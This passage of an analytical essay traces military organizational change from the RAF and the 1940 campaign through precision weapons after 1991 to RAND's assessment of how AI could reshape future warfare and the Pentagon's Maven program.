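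In 1918 the British government merged the air arms of the Army and the Navy into the Royal Air Force (RAF), the first large independent air force. The new service had its own ministry, budget and promotions, and both older services lost missions to it. By the tests used here, this was a much clearer reorganization than Germany's creation of panzer divisions.

Because the RAF was a separate service, its leaders had strong reasons to develop air power for its own sake. In the 1930s it built a defense system that linked radar stations, control rooms and fighters. Murray and O'Leary credit the Channel and the RAF's Fighter Command with saving Britain from France's fate. An air arm under the Army would probably have had to spend more on supporting troops and less on defending cities.

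Soldiers and sailors were worse off as a result. RAF leaders thought bombing an enemy's homeland was their main job and gave little attention to cooperation with ground forces. One of the bombers they sent to France, the Fairey Battle, was nearly obsolete. The Navy did not regain full control of its carrier aircraft until 1939.

But separation cannot fully explain poor cooperation, because by 1940 Germany and France had independent air forces too. Germany's Luftwaffe grew partly out of the army. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* recounts how Seeckt hid a core group of aviation officers in his army staff while the Versailles treaty banned an air force. That shared background may have helped the two services work together. In 1940 the Luftwaffe placed liaison officers with every army corps and panzer division and concentrated nearly half of its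 dive bombers in one formation that specialized in supporting troops.

The Germans also benefited from greater numbers. They had six times as many medium bombers as the French, and Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that only a quarter of French combat aircraft were operational on the Western Front. The campaign is therefore weaker evidence for the German model of air support than it first appears. Later in 1940 the Luftwaffe failed to defeat Fighter Command, which was designed to defend Britain against air attack. Supporters of separate drone forces now face a similar choice between giving drones their own advocates and keeping them close to the troops who need them.

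### Biddle's objection

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, rejects the idea that tanks revolutionized war in 1940. He argues that results in battle depend mainly on force employment, meaning the tactics and operational methods each side uses. In *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver*, Biddle (2022) says that deep, well-hidden defenses backed by reserves have been very hard to break through quickly since at least 1917. A fast victory normally requires a "permissive opponent" who has neglected these precautions.

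His best evidence comes from later in the same war. German tanks failed to break through prepared Soviet defenses quickly at Kursk in 1943, and British tanks failed to break through prepared German defenses quickly in Operation Goodwood in 1944. If tanks and radios had made fast breakthroughs generally possible, these attacks should have worked. Their failure makes the French general's warning about cheap antitank shells seem more reasonable than it did in June 1940.

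France was certainly permissive. Shuster (2023) argues in *Trying Not to Lose It* that Gamelin's plan doomed the Allies before the fighting started, and that bad doctrine only made matters worse. An early version of the plan kept much of the French Seventh Army in reserve near Reims. In March 1940 Gamelin decided to send that army, which included some of his most mobile divisions, to Breda in the Netherlands. He left older reservists to hold part of the front at Sedan, where the main German attack came. On 30 April the French military attaché in Bern warned that the Germans would attack at Sedan between 8 and 10 May, but Gamelin did not change his plan.

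Once the Germans had crossed the Meuse, too few troops stood between them and the sea. Maxime Weygand, who replaced Gamelin during the campaign, recalled that the Allies lost at least three quarters of their most modern equipment (quoted in Intersec, 2024).

France in 1940 illustrates Biddle's theory but was not one of its main tests. His book *Military Power* tests the theory on battles of 1918, 1944 and 1991, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*. Biddle also accepts that superior numbers or technology can sometimes outweigh better methods, according to *Biddle* (2006) on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money.

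Murray and O'Leary's paper contains a reply to Biddle, although they were not writing about him. Like Krepinevich on 1940, they credit new concepts and doctrine more than equipment. If they are right, Biddle's finding that methods matter more than machines is not evidence against a revolution, because the new methods were the revolution. But any victory by a better-trained army could then count as a revolution, whatever its equipment.

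In March 1918, German infantry broke through the British front with tactics much like those they used on the Meuse in 1940. But they advanced on foot, and the Allies brought up reserves in time to stop them. In 1940 the infantry again opened the gap, but this time tanks reached the coast a week after the first crossing. Infantry tactics therefore explain the breakthrough, while engines and radio explain how the Germans then encircled several armies.

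French mistakes explain why nothing stopped the Germans on the way. If the Seventh Army had still been near Reims, the attack might well have become the slow advance with heavy losses that Biddle describes. France would not have been defeated without both the German reorganization and the French errors, and the campaign gives us no good way to judge which contributed more.

The two views differ in practice over how much a military must change today. Biddle (2023), in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, accepts that forces must keep adapting but sees a weak case for dramatic, discontinuous change. Murray's position is close to Biddle's. Military Strategy Magazine reports that Murray found past military revolutions to be cumulative, and cites Germany's study of the First World War as an example.

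### What each side takes from 1940

For people who expect AI to reorganize national security, Germany's defeat of France in 1940 shows that better organization can decide a campaign between countries with similar technology. France had the tanks but started reorganizing too late, and its first heavy armored divisions had trained for only three months when Germany attacked. Two militaries that can buy equally good AI models could differ just as much in how well they fight with them.

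Germany's advantage lasted only two years, though that was long enough to conquer France. Rivals studied the German method and built armored forces of their own. When American troops arrived in North Africa in 1942, they had a full set of FM radios and an organization designed to use them. Such a short lead fits badly with Horowitz's expectation that organizational change gives the first adopter a long one. Murray and O'Leary attribute Germany's eventual defeat to its grand strategy.

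Those who expect absorption can point out that Germany created no armored service and kept more than nine tenths of its divisions in a traditional form. Murray and O'Leary conclude that a military does not have to transform its whole force. They recommend adding new capabilities in small packages, experimenting aggressively and retiring some older units while keeping the rest effective. A defense ministry could adopt AI this way without abolishing any commands.

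Ten panzer divisions were enough, however, only because the rest of the army could work with them. The German infantry, which opened the way across the Meuse, had trained for more than fifteen years under a doctrine of quick decisions by junior leaders. France also had a few armored divisions inside a traditional army, but that army's command was too slow to use them. A military that adds a few AI units without changing its training and command methods would resemble France more than Germany.

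## Computers and precision weapons after the 1991 Gulf War

In January and February 1991, a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 43 days. About 150 Americans died in battle, while most estimates of Iraqi military deaths run into the tens of thousands. Many defense analysts concluded that sensors, computers and guided weapons had produced a revolution in military affairs. In 1940 Germany had beaten an enemy with machines similar to its own, but Iraq had nothing to match the American equipment. Over the next two decades the United States bought much more of that equipment but mostly kept its old organization, so its experience shows how far technology alone can change a military.

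### From Soviet theorists to the Pentagon

The idea had appeared by the late 1970s, when Soviet officers began to write that American technology would soon transform warfare. They worried about projects such as Assault Breaker, a plan to use radar to find tank columns far behind the front and missiles to destroy them. They called the general design a "reconnaissance-strike complex", in which sensors find targets, a network passes on the data, and accurate long-range weapons quickly hit the targets. Daniels explains that such a system threatened the Soviet plan for war in Europe, which depended on larger numbers and successive waves of troops.

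Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment noticed these writings and recommended that the United States invest more in the weapons, partly because the Soviets seemed so afraid of them. Around the time of the Gulf War, Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, then his military assistant, to judge whether the Soviets were right. *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich 2002) reproduces the assessment Krepinevich circulated in July 1992. He agreed that a revolution had begun but thought it was at an early stage, roughly where tanks and aircraft had been in the early 1920s.

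Krepinevich drew his reasons from the Gulf War. American forces took nearly six months to connect their systems and even then used only a fraction of the systems' potential. They had trouble finding mobile Scud missiles and telling which targets they had already destroyed. Krepinevich thought better integration and organization would do more to solve these problems than new technology. He expected future enemies to use decoys, tunnels and electronic jamming, and some to seek nuclear weapons. He also suggested that a military might soon be able to strike an enemy's leadership, communications and power supply all at once, without first defeating most of its army.

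The favorable reviews surprised him because the assessment implied that the services needed fundamental reform. Pentagon leaders soon accepted that a revolution was under way, according to *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* in Issues in Science and Technology, but they could accept the idea without changing much. Watts's *Precision Strike* quotes Marshall's complaint that "very few draw the significant consequences that should flow from that belief".

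By 1994, when Krepinevich published his article in The National Interest, many people thought the revolution had already happened. He disagreed, partly because American aircraft had dropped about 9,000 laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia in 1972, roughly as many as in the Gulf War. He also warned that cheap information technology might help rivals catch up. In a 1995 Army study, Kievit and Metz describe more optimistic analysts, who hoped that a small but very advanced American military could protect the country's interests with unprecedented efficiency.

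### Four air campaigns

More than nine tenths of the weapons that aircraft used in the 1991 Gulf War were unguided bombs. In 2003, most of the weapons that American and allied aircraft used in Iraq were guided.

| Campaign | Days | Guided weapons used | Per day | Share of all air weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Kuwait, 1991 | 43 | 17,162 | 399 | 7–8% |
| Serbia and Kosovo, 1999 | 78 | 6,708 | 86 | About 30% |
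| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | 176 | 12,001 | 68 | Nearly 60% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | 17,799 | 593 | 68% |

The counts come from Watts's *Six Decades of Guided Munitions* (2006). The 1991 share uses the total of 227,000 bombs in StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2003), and the 2003 share comes from an Air Force report summarized in Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003). The shares for 1999 and 2001–02 are rough. Counting rules also differ. For example, Air Force Magazine (2003) gives 19,948 guided weapons for the 2003 campaign.

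Weapons had improved greatly by 1991. In Vietnam, American pilots tried to fire the Sparrow air-to-air missile 612 times and shot down 56 aircraft, a success rate of 9%. In 1991 a later version with solid-state electronics destroyed at least 24 aircraft in 44 attempts. F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets with 80% of the bombs they dropped in the Gulf War. Watts estimates that an F-117 averaged 1.4 successful strikes per flight, while a B-17 bomber in the Second World War averaged 0.001 or fewer.

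Laser guidance required clear air because clouds and smoke block the beam. The Joint Direct Attack Munition, first used in 1999, solved this problem with a tail kit that steers an ordinary bomb by satellite navigation. Each kit cost about $24,000, compared with almost $2 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile. At 250 a day, a month of strikes would cost $180 million with the kits and $14.7 billion with Tomahawks. The kits were cheap enough that the Air Force could afford to guide most of its bombs.

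The 2003 campaign was a fair test of Krepinevich's boldest suggestion, and the results were mixed. American aircraft could strike leaders and communications from the first night, but only 9% of the points they hit belonged to the Iraqi regime, while about 78% were hit in missions against ground forces. The coalition still had to defeat the Iraqi army, though aircraft did far more of that work than before. Dave Johnson of RAND, whose findings Watts cites, counted more than 15,500 strikes against ground forces by fixed-wing aircraft. The Army's Apache helicopters flew fewer than 80 deep-attack missions, which strike far behind the front. In practice, much of the deep-attack mission had moved to the Air Force, but the Army kept its helicopters and its claim to the mission.

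### Why some units waited for decades

Guided weapons did not spread through the American military at one speed. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, traces them back to the Second World War and compares how several groups within the services took them up:

- Submarine crews began turning to guided torpedoes for fights with other submarines before that war had ended. A submerged target can turn, dive and change speed, so an unguided torpedo had almost no chance of hitting it.
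- Fighter pilots kept the Sparrow despite its poor record in Vietnam, since they had to stop Soviet bombers from delivering nuclear weapons in any weather.
- Air Force bombing units had laser-guided bombs by 1968, and about half of them hit. The units fully embraced them only in 1991. Pilots took pride in their skill at dive bombing, and most of their targets stood still, so it was easy to find reasons to wait.
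- Tank crews still relied mainly on cannon in 2007. Their guns could reliably hit another tank at three or four kilometers, and they saw little need for missiles.

Watts concludes that people adopt an immature technology early when the old method clearly can't do the job, and that culture matters most when the old method still works tolerably well. This conclusion adds the old method's performance to the factors in Horowitz's theory. It also suggests that combat success may not be enough to change minds, since laser-guided bombs had already performed very well in 1972.

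Watts was unsure whether to call these changes a revolution. The shift from most bombs missing to most hitting is profound, but a change that takes more than six decades could just as well be called an evolution.

### Rumsfeld's transformation

Donald Rumsfeld, who became defense secretary in 2001, tried to turn the theory into policy under the name "transformation". He wanted lighter, faster forces with better networks, and set up an Office of Force Transformation to promote them. In 2002, after a public fight with the Army, he cancelled the Crusader, a heavy howitzer meant to replace the Army's existing one. During his tenure the Army also began to replace the division with the smaller brigade as its main unit for deployment.

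The program did not change the main structure of the armed forces. No service disappeared or lost its central mission. The Army's most ambitious project of the period, Future Combat Systems, was canceled, and Plummer uses its cancellation as a warning. The Pentagon closed the Office of Force Transformation in 2006, the year Rumsfeld left.

Even people who wanted a revolution were disappointed. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, an essay that expects AI and autonomous systems to transform warfare, lists "transformation" as one of several names for a change that Washington has called for since 1992 and failed to deliver. Daniels notes that in 2022 the US military was still trying to connect "sensors to shooters," a goal it had pursued since the Gulf War.

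The wars that began in 2001 make it hard to judge how much of this was due to resistance. Rumsfeld had to run two long campaigns with the forces he had, and a military at war has little time to rebuild itself for a different enemy. But the wars also sped up the use of drones, because commanders urgently needed them.

### Scoring the predictions

Supporters of the revolution in military affairs often cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Some argued that vehicles, rockets and other equipment were beginning to improve at a comparable pace. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution doubted this, and in 2000 he predicted how fast 29 military technologies would advance over the next 20 years. *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018) compares those predictions with what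 happened.

He used three grades. "Moderate" meant an improvement of up to a few tens of percent, and "high" meant roughly 50 to 100%. "Revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they previously couldn't attempt.

| Prediction in 2000 | Technologies | Verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | Computer hardware and software both met the prediction |
| High | 8 | Robotics was revolutionary; the other seven were only moderate |
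| Moderate | 19 | Seventeen were moderate; radar and missiles were high |

Computing advanced much faster than most other fields. A chip held about 10 million transistors in 2000 and more than a billion by 2015. Large warships still sailed at around 30 knots, as they had a century earlier, and the F-22 fighter had roughly the same top speed as the F-16, a generation older. Biological sensors, for which O'Hanlon had high hopes, still took up to 15 minutes to identify a narrow range of germs. An American aircraft carrier could still fail to detect a nearby submarine, as happened in 2006 when a Chinese submarine surfaced about five miles from one.

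O'Hanlon gives himself an A-minus, which is generous. He got 19 of the 29 technologies right, but none of the eight he rated "high". Predicting moderate progress for every technology would have been right 24 times, but wrong about computers, which did more than any other technology on the list to change what forces could do. Because the scorecard counts explosives and software equally, it is good evidence against a general acceleration but weaker evidence about how much a single fast-moving field can change.

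The two mistakes O'Hanlon regrets most both involve computing. He underestimated robotics because he examined each technology separately and missed what small, cheap processors would do when combined with aircraft and sensors. He also did not foresee how vulnerable computers would make the forces that relied on them. In 2017 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that it could not confidently vouch for the cybersecurity of almost any major American weapon. A retired Army general told O'Hanlon that logisticians lost track of supplies in 1991 and did much better in 2003, but that a cyberattack might return them to the "dark ages".

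AI is software, so it belongs to computing, the field that improved fastest. But a drone that uses AI still needs an engine, fuel and explosives, which improved slowly. In 2018, O'Hanlon thought AI, robotics and cyber operations might make the following two decades somewhat more revolutionary than the previous two.

### What precision did not solve

American forces defeated the Taliban government in 2001 and the Iraqi army in 2003 with few losses, then spent years fighting insurgents. Guided bombs are useful only when the target's location is known. According to O'Hanlon, no sensor could reliably find enemy fighters on foot at a distance, and no technology could neutralize rifles and homemade bombs. Commercial computing also gave insurgents encrypted messages, online recruiting and accurate navigation.

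The United States rushed the Mine-Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) vehicle into service against roadside bombs. The military could adapt quickly when its soldiers were dying, but the MRAP mostly used old technology and didn't need any of the technologies considered revolutionary.

Lindsay writes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that armed forces have become more dependent on information systems over the past half century, but also "more fraught with coordination problems" and more frustrated in long conflicts. His field studies show part of the reason. Military pilots widely adopted FalconView, a mapping program for ordinary personal computers that was developed outside the Air Force's main system for planning missions. They and other users kept adapting it to their own jobs, which made it more useful to each unit but could make it harder for units to work together.

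Lindsay also served with a special operations unit in western Iraq. The unit used its excellent surveillance and databases mainly to plan the raids it already preferred, even though the wider campaign depended heavily on relations with local tribes. The software was absorbed very directly, by strengthening an existing routine. An AI model that finds more targets will help a unit that should be hunting them, but it may mislead a unit that should be doing something else.

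### Why so few countries copied it

In the early 1990s many observers expected other countries to adopt precision strike quickly, according to CSBA's *Precision Strike*, but they were mostly wrong. Watts found in 2007 that only the United States could use guided weapons and the networks behind them promptly anywhere in the world. Other countries had found this capability harder and more expensive to copy than armored divisions had been around 1940.

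Part of the cost was the Global Positioning System, whose satellites were so expensive to maintain that no other country had matched its worldwide coverage. Britain and France had the technical ability to build long-range systems but did not spend the money. Complexity was the larger obstacle, because although a country can hit an airfield with an accurate missile and a map, hitting a moving truck requires connecting sensors, navigation, communications and weapons well enough that the truck is still in range when the weapon arrives.

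The American lead in precision strike lasted well over a decade, which fits Horowitz's theory better than Germany's short lead in armored warfare does. But the lead did not change which state was strongest, because the United States already was. By 2018, O'Hanlon thought China and Russia were gradually becoming strong in precision strike too.

### China's answer

China's leaders studied the Gulf War closely because their own army, like Iraq's, relied on large numbers and old equipment. China's military came to adopt a doctrine of "informatized" war, in which each side tries to control information and deny it to the other. Daniels describes this as a way to counter American advantages without matching every weapon. Some Chinese strategists now write of "intelligentized" war, in which AI would also help China influence how an enemy perceives events and makes decisions.

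At the end of 2015 China created the Strategic Support Force, which combined space, cyber and electronic warfare units. It took people and missions from older departments and had its own commander, so it was a much clearer reorganization than anything Rumsfeld achieved. In April 2024 China dissolved it. A new Information Support Force took responsibility for military networks, and the space and cyber units became separate forces. All three report directly to the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party controls the armed forces.

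The Strategic Support Force lasted less than nine years, which shows that staff, missions and high-level support do not make a new organization permanent. China removed the layer of command that had joined space and cyber operations, but it did not give those operations back to the old departments. The US Army, by contrast, returned to more conventional divisions after its Pentomic experiment. China's leaders have said little about why they dissolved the force, so outsiders can only guess whether it had failed, had become too hard to control or had served its purpose. The force would have looked like a lasting new service in 2016, but its dissolution does not mean that nothing had changed.

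None of these changes was primarily about AI. Chinese military researchers have adapted Meta's openly available Llama model for intelligence work, but a research project is weak evidence that ordinary units use such tools. Daniels suggests watching for new doctrine that changes training and for reliable ways to test AI at scale. By that standard, a Chinese manual for training brigades to fight with AI would be better evidence of adoption than another essay on intelligentized war.

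## RAND's assessment of four contests in future war

O'Hanlon's scorecard measured how fast each technology had improved. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) instead assumed that AI had removed human intelligence as a constraint on armed forces, and examined which constraints would remain. Burdette wrote the paper with six RAND colleagues, including Karl Mueller, who doubts that states would sabotage a rival's AGI project.

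RAND's researchers examined four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. They concluded that the US military should look for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. They call the assessment preliminary and say only that the military "might need to change important aspects" of how it operates. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a news account that sets out their reasoning, makes the stronger claim that forces that simply add AI to their existing methods will lose to forces that rethink everything.

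### Quantity against quality

For decades the Pentagon has preferred small numbers of very capable, expensive weapons. Burdette and his colleagues think AI could favor larger numbers of cheaper ones. They illustrate this with Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War. It describes a battle in which every system on one side can fire at any system on the other:

*fighting strength = effectiveness × number²*

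Effectiveness means how quickly one system destroys enemy systems. One hundred advanced systems with an effectiveness of 4 have a strength of 4 × 100², or 40,000. Two hundred cheap systems with an effectiveness of 1 have the same strength.

Following the fight minute by minute shows why the number is squared. Suppose an advanced system destroys an enemy every 25 minutes on average and a cheap one every 100 minutes. In the first minute, 100 advanced systems destroy four of 200 cheap ones and lose two of their own, so each side loses 2%. Against 300 cheap systems, the advanced force loses 3% in the first minute and the cheap force only 1.3%. The advanced force therefore loses a larger share of its firepower, and the gap grows each minute. By the end, the cheap force has destroyed all 100 advanced systems and has about 224 left, the square root of 90,000 − 40,000.

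Doubling the size of a force therefore quadruples its strength, while doubling its lethality only doubles it, as *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains. The article adds that massing forces helps only while there is room for more of them to move and fire. In a mountain pass or a narrow strait, most of a large force has to wait to fight. Lanchester's linear law applies in such cases, and strength is effectiveness times number. The 100 advanced systems then have a strength of 400 against 300, and they win with 25 left.

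Other conditions can also reverse the result, even if the weapons stay the same. The numbers below are invented, and every row except the linear-law one uses the square law.

| 100 advanced systems against 300 cheap ones | Advanced strength | Cheap strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can fire from the start | 40,000 | 90,000 | Cheap force wins with 224 left |
| Forces meet one pair at a time (linear law) | 400 | 300 | Advanced force wins with 25 left |
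| Range: advanced systems destroy 100 before the rest can fire back | 40,000 | 40,000 | Even |
| Jamming disables 120 cheap systems | 40,000 | 32,400 | Advanced force wins with 44 left |
| Supply: cheap systems arrive in three separate waves of 100 | 40,000 | 30,000 in total | Advanced force wins with 50 left |

Jamming is a serious threat to today's drones. Scharre notes in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that most drones in Ukraine are remotely piloted, so they depend completely on the link to their operators. A drone that can finish its mission without that link is much harder to stop by jamming. AI may therefore help a large force more by keeping its drones operating despite jamming than by making each one deadlier.

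In RAND's example, 950 cheap drones fight 300 autonomous jets that are nine times as effective. The square law gives the drones a strength of 902,500 and the jets 810,000, so the drones win with about 304 left. ScienceBlog says the cheaper force wins "every time", but that is true only because the equation leaves out luck. If the jets were ten and a half times as effective, they would win.

The article also describes the jets as killing nine enemy aircraft for every jet lost. Under the square law, this happens only when the two sides have equal numbers. Against 950 drones, the jets would destroy 646 and lose all 300, or about two kills for each loss. If they could keep up nine kills per loss, they would destroy all 950 drones and have 194 jets left, as the linear law predicts. The result therefore depends on whether all the drones can attack at once.

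The factor of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. By the square law, three Mustangs for every jet were enough to match it. Burdette and his colleagues suggest that this is probably about the largest advantage in quality a country can get over a sophisticated rival, but the evidence for that limit is thin because it comes from one aircraft in one war.

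AI changes the argument most on price. The RAND group estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would, so three robots would cost about 64% as much as one J-20. In the past, a side that relied on numbers to overcome better weapons had to spend more overall, but with these robots it would spend less. Robots need no ejection seats, life support or pilot training, and a military could store them for years like missiles.

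If the opposing aircraft is nine times as effective as a robot, this saving disappears once the robot costs more than a third as much. Fighter prices have tended to rise. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Frank Kendall estimated as Air Force secretary that a planned crewed fighter would cost $300 million. The Pentagon planned to buy 86 fighters in fiscal 2025, 72% fewer than in 1985. Robotic aircraft could also become more expensive and be bought in smaller numbers if officials keep adding sensors and armor to them, which the RAND group warns against.

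A cheap force also has to replace its losses. Peter Layton, of Griffith University in Australia, cites RAND research on the lessons China has drawn from the war in Ukraine. In a long war, American industry might be unable to replace losses quickly, and the country's lead in technology would shrink. The size of a force at the start of a war would then matter less than the number of factories that can keep producing.

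### Hiding against finding

Neither law helps a force that cannot find its targets. Burdette and his colleagues think the fog of war will remain and might even thicken. Many other people expect AI to make the battlefield almost transparent, because it can combine satellite images, radar and radio intercepts faster than any analyst.

RAND expects militaries to build "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception. Such a system could direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops while no satellite is overhead. It might also reveal some real forces on purpose to add to the confusion. The enemy would see plenty of targets but struggle to tell which were real. Past deceptions, such as the imaginary armies that misled Germany before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs, but AI could make this work routine.

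Edward Geist, who co-wrote the study, had proposed the idea with Blumenthal in War on the Rocks in 2019. They argued that software for detecting fakes needs genuine examples for comparison. An army could spoil that comparison by adding signs of fakery to its real radio traffic, so that the enemy dismisses it as fake.

The RAND group also argues that combining data from several sensors is an NP-hard problem, meaning that nobody knows a method for solving it that is always fast. If three sensors each report ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports. Adding ten convincing decoys raises that number to about 6 followed by 36 zeros.

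This argument is weaker than it seems, because delivery companies face NP-hard routing problems every day and find good routes without checking every possibility. Deception planners also face hard calculations. The group's better argument is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyze information it doesn't have. If no sensor has covered the inside of a barn, more computing power will not reveal whether there is a tank in it.

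Current evidence supports the finding, though partly for a different reason. In *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021), Layton wrote that AI finds objects in cluttered surroundings better and much faster than people, but is easy to fool. Plummer's marines in a cardboard box are an example. Better AI might detect the marines despite the box, but it could not make up for a lack of data.

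China is already preparing for this contest. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how Chinese troops learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors. They also practice feeding false data to enemy systems and recognizing when their own AI is wrong. This training shows that China takes deceiving AI seriously, but not how well the methods would work in a war.

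If hiding keeps up with finding, large ships and aircraft are in less danger than Mitre's example of a systemic shift implies. That would also strengthen Fearon's argument about nuclear retaliation, which already relied partly on decoys.

### Centralized against decentralized command

Burdette and his colleagues think armed forces will keep mission command, which the panzer divisions practiced in 1940 and in which senior leaders set the objective and local units decide how to reach it. They expect neither of the extremes that AI could in principle allow: one very capable system at headquarters directing every unit, or swarms making all their own decisions.

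RAND's reason is that people at different levels know different things. A company commander can see that a bridge is down, while headquarters knows where the reserves are and what the government wants. AI can help both think faster, but it does not give either of them the other's information. A perfect network could share that information, so the finding depends partly on enemies being able to disrupt communications. Enemies very likely can, and CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes a Chinese strategy of attacking American decision networks with cyber operations, jamming and long-range missiles.

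That report makes a stronger case for change than RAND's study. It traces the American staff system to Napoleon's time and calls it too slow for a war in which AI agents act in milliseconds. It recommends smaller staffs, with AI that combines intelligence and suggests actions in minutes instead of days. These changes are compatible with mission command, since every level could keep its authority even if it lost half its staff officers. But those officers would lose jobs and influence, so they have reason to resist.

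Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) goes much further, predicting that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of wars after 2030 and that any country that insists on human control or supervision will lose. RAND's argument does not directly refute this, because how far down the hierarchy to make decisions is a separate question from whether people should make them. An AI at headquarters and another at the front would still have different information, and they might divide decisions between them much as officers do now.

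Armies have started to test new arrangements. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes a December 2025 exercise in Colorado in which a division spread its command post across several locations. Dispersal makes a headquarters harder to hit, but it does not by itself give junior leaders more freedom to decide.

### Cyber offense against cyber defense

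Attackers on computer networks now have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. Burdette and his colleagues think AI could begin to reverse this by helping programmers write software that has far fewer flaws when it enters service.

Removing software flaws gives defenders a decisive advantage only when almost none are left, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one, the attacker is over 99% likely to find at least one. Removing 90 of the flaws cuts that chance to 40%. But attackers have AI too, and if it raises their chance of finding each remaining flaw to 25%, they are 94% likely to find at least one.

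Sulmeyer, writing for RAND in the same year, stresses the gains for attackers. He thinks a shortage of experts is the main reason cyber operations haven't had strategic effects, and that AI will ease the shortage. The two views fit different periods. New software might become much safer, but a weapon designed before AI could check its code keeps its flaws until somebody rewrites that code. Attackers could therefore gain first, even if defenders benefit more in the end.

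AI tools also give attackers a new target. An enemy who takes over an AI security monitor may get access to the whole network it protects. In Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, said the Army was at a "very nascent stage" in learning to defend the AI it uses, and that developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived. In an exercise, the Army and technology companies explored ways to lure and manipulate enemy AI agents, so deception may become as useful in networks as it is on battlefields.

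### New equipment or new organization

The four findings would require different amounts of organizational change.

| Finding | New equipment | Changes to organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Cheap autonomous aircraft and other drones | Fewer pilots, money moved away from crewed aircraft, commanders who accept losses |
| Deception | Decoys and planning software | Someone with authority over the movements and radio traffic of many units |
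| Mission command | AI tools that work without a link to headquarters | Little where units already practice it; smaller staffs if CSIS is right |
| Cyber resilience | Tools that write and check code | Few changes to combat units; money and staff to replace old software |

The finding on mass most clearly threatens existing organizations. An air force that keeps thousands of robots in storage needs fewer squadrons and pilots, and it needs pilots to approve that change. A service can instead keep its careers and budgets as they are and buy a small number of robots to support its crewed aircraft, as the Navy did after its X-47B experiment. But the square law rewards large numbers, so this choice gives up most of the advantage the RAND group describes.

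Deception needs less reorganization, because an existing headquarters could run the software. That headquarters would still need the authority to order a tank brigade to move at an inconvenient hour because a satellite will be out of range. Army Cyber Command's plans look more like absorption. It intends to test AI tools in cycles of 30 to 90 days before buying them through the normal process.

The RAND group considers the organizational challenge as great as the technological one. It thinks the advantage might go to the side that manages the change best, not necessarily the United States or the side with the best algorithms.

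### When AI falls short of the assumption

Assuming away the limits of intelligence is like making *s* infinite in the bottleneck formula, so that whatever AI cannot speed up determines the result. This makes the study a useful check on claims about superintelligence, because even a much smarter machine would need enough aircraft and could not see inside a closed barn. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* likewise argues that, although AGI could make better and faster decisions than people, political and military realities would make both advantages less revolutionary than they sound.

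Some of RAND's findings depend more than others on how capable AI becomes. The findings on mission command and hiding would hold even if AI were less capable than RAND assumes, because mission command already works without AI and weaker AI is easier to fool. The case for mass is less secure. If poor software made each of RAND's 950 drones half as effective, they would lose to the 300 jets, and it would take about 1,273 drones to match them. The hope for cyber defense depends most on capable AI, because small improvements in code may not keep up with better attackers.

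The study also leaves open when such AI will arrive and whether armed forces will adopt it. The square law may show that 950 drones beat 300 jets, but it can't be used to predict whether an air force run by pilots will buy the drones. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, expects social, organizational, cultural and doctrinal factors, as well as technical ones, to shape AI's effect on the military balance.

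Timing matters even if every military eventually adopts the same tools. Suppose one state had good deception software and well-checked code two years before its rival. For those two years it could hide its own forces, find the rival's more easily and break into networks that still ran old software. The rival could lose a war in that time, whatever the long-run balance between hiding and finding or between attack and defense.

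## The Pentagon's Maven and GenAI.mil programs

The Pentagon's two best-known AI platforms are far more modest than the AI RAND's researchers assumed. The Maven Smart System helps military staffs find and strike targets, and GenAI.mil gives employees chatbots for office work. Both spread rapidly in 2026, so they are a good test of how much a military can change its work without changing who is in charge.

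### From drone video to a program of record

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and satellites added to the backlog. One analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of images from the commercial satellite operator Maxar, according to a company executive quoted in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up Project Maven, a small team led by Marine colonel Drew Cukor, to apply AI to the problem. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

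Cukor wanted to use AI to connect the people who find targets with the people who fire at them. He found willing partners in the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. After soldiers confirmed the choice, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

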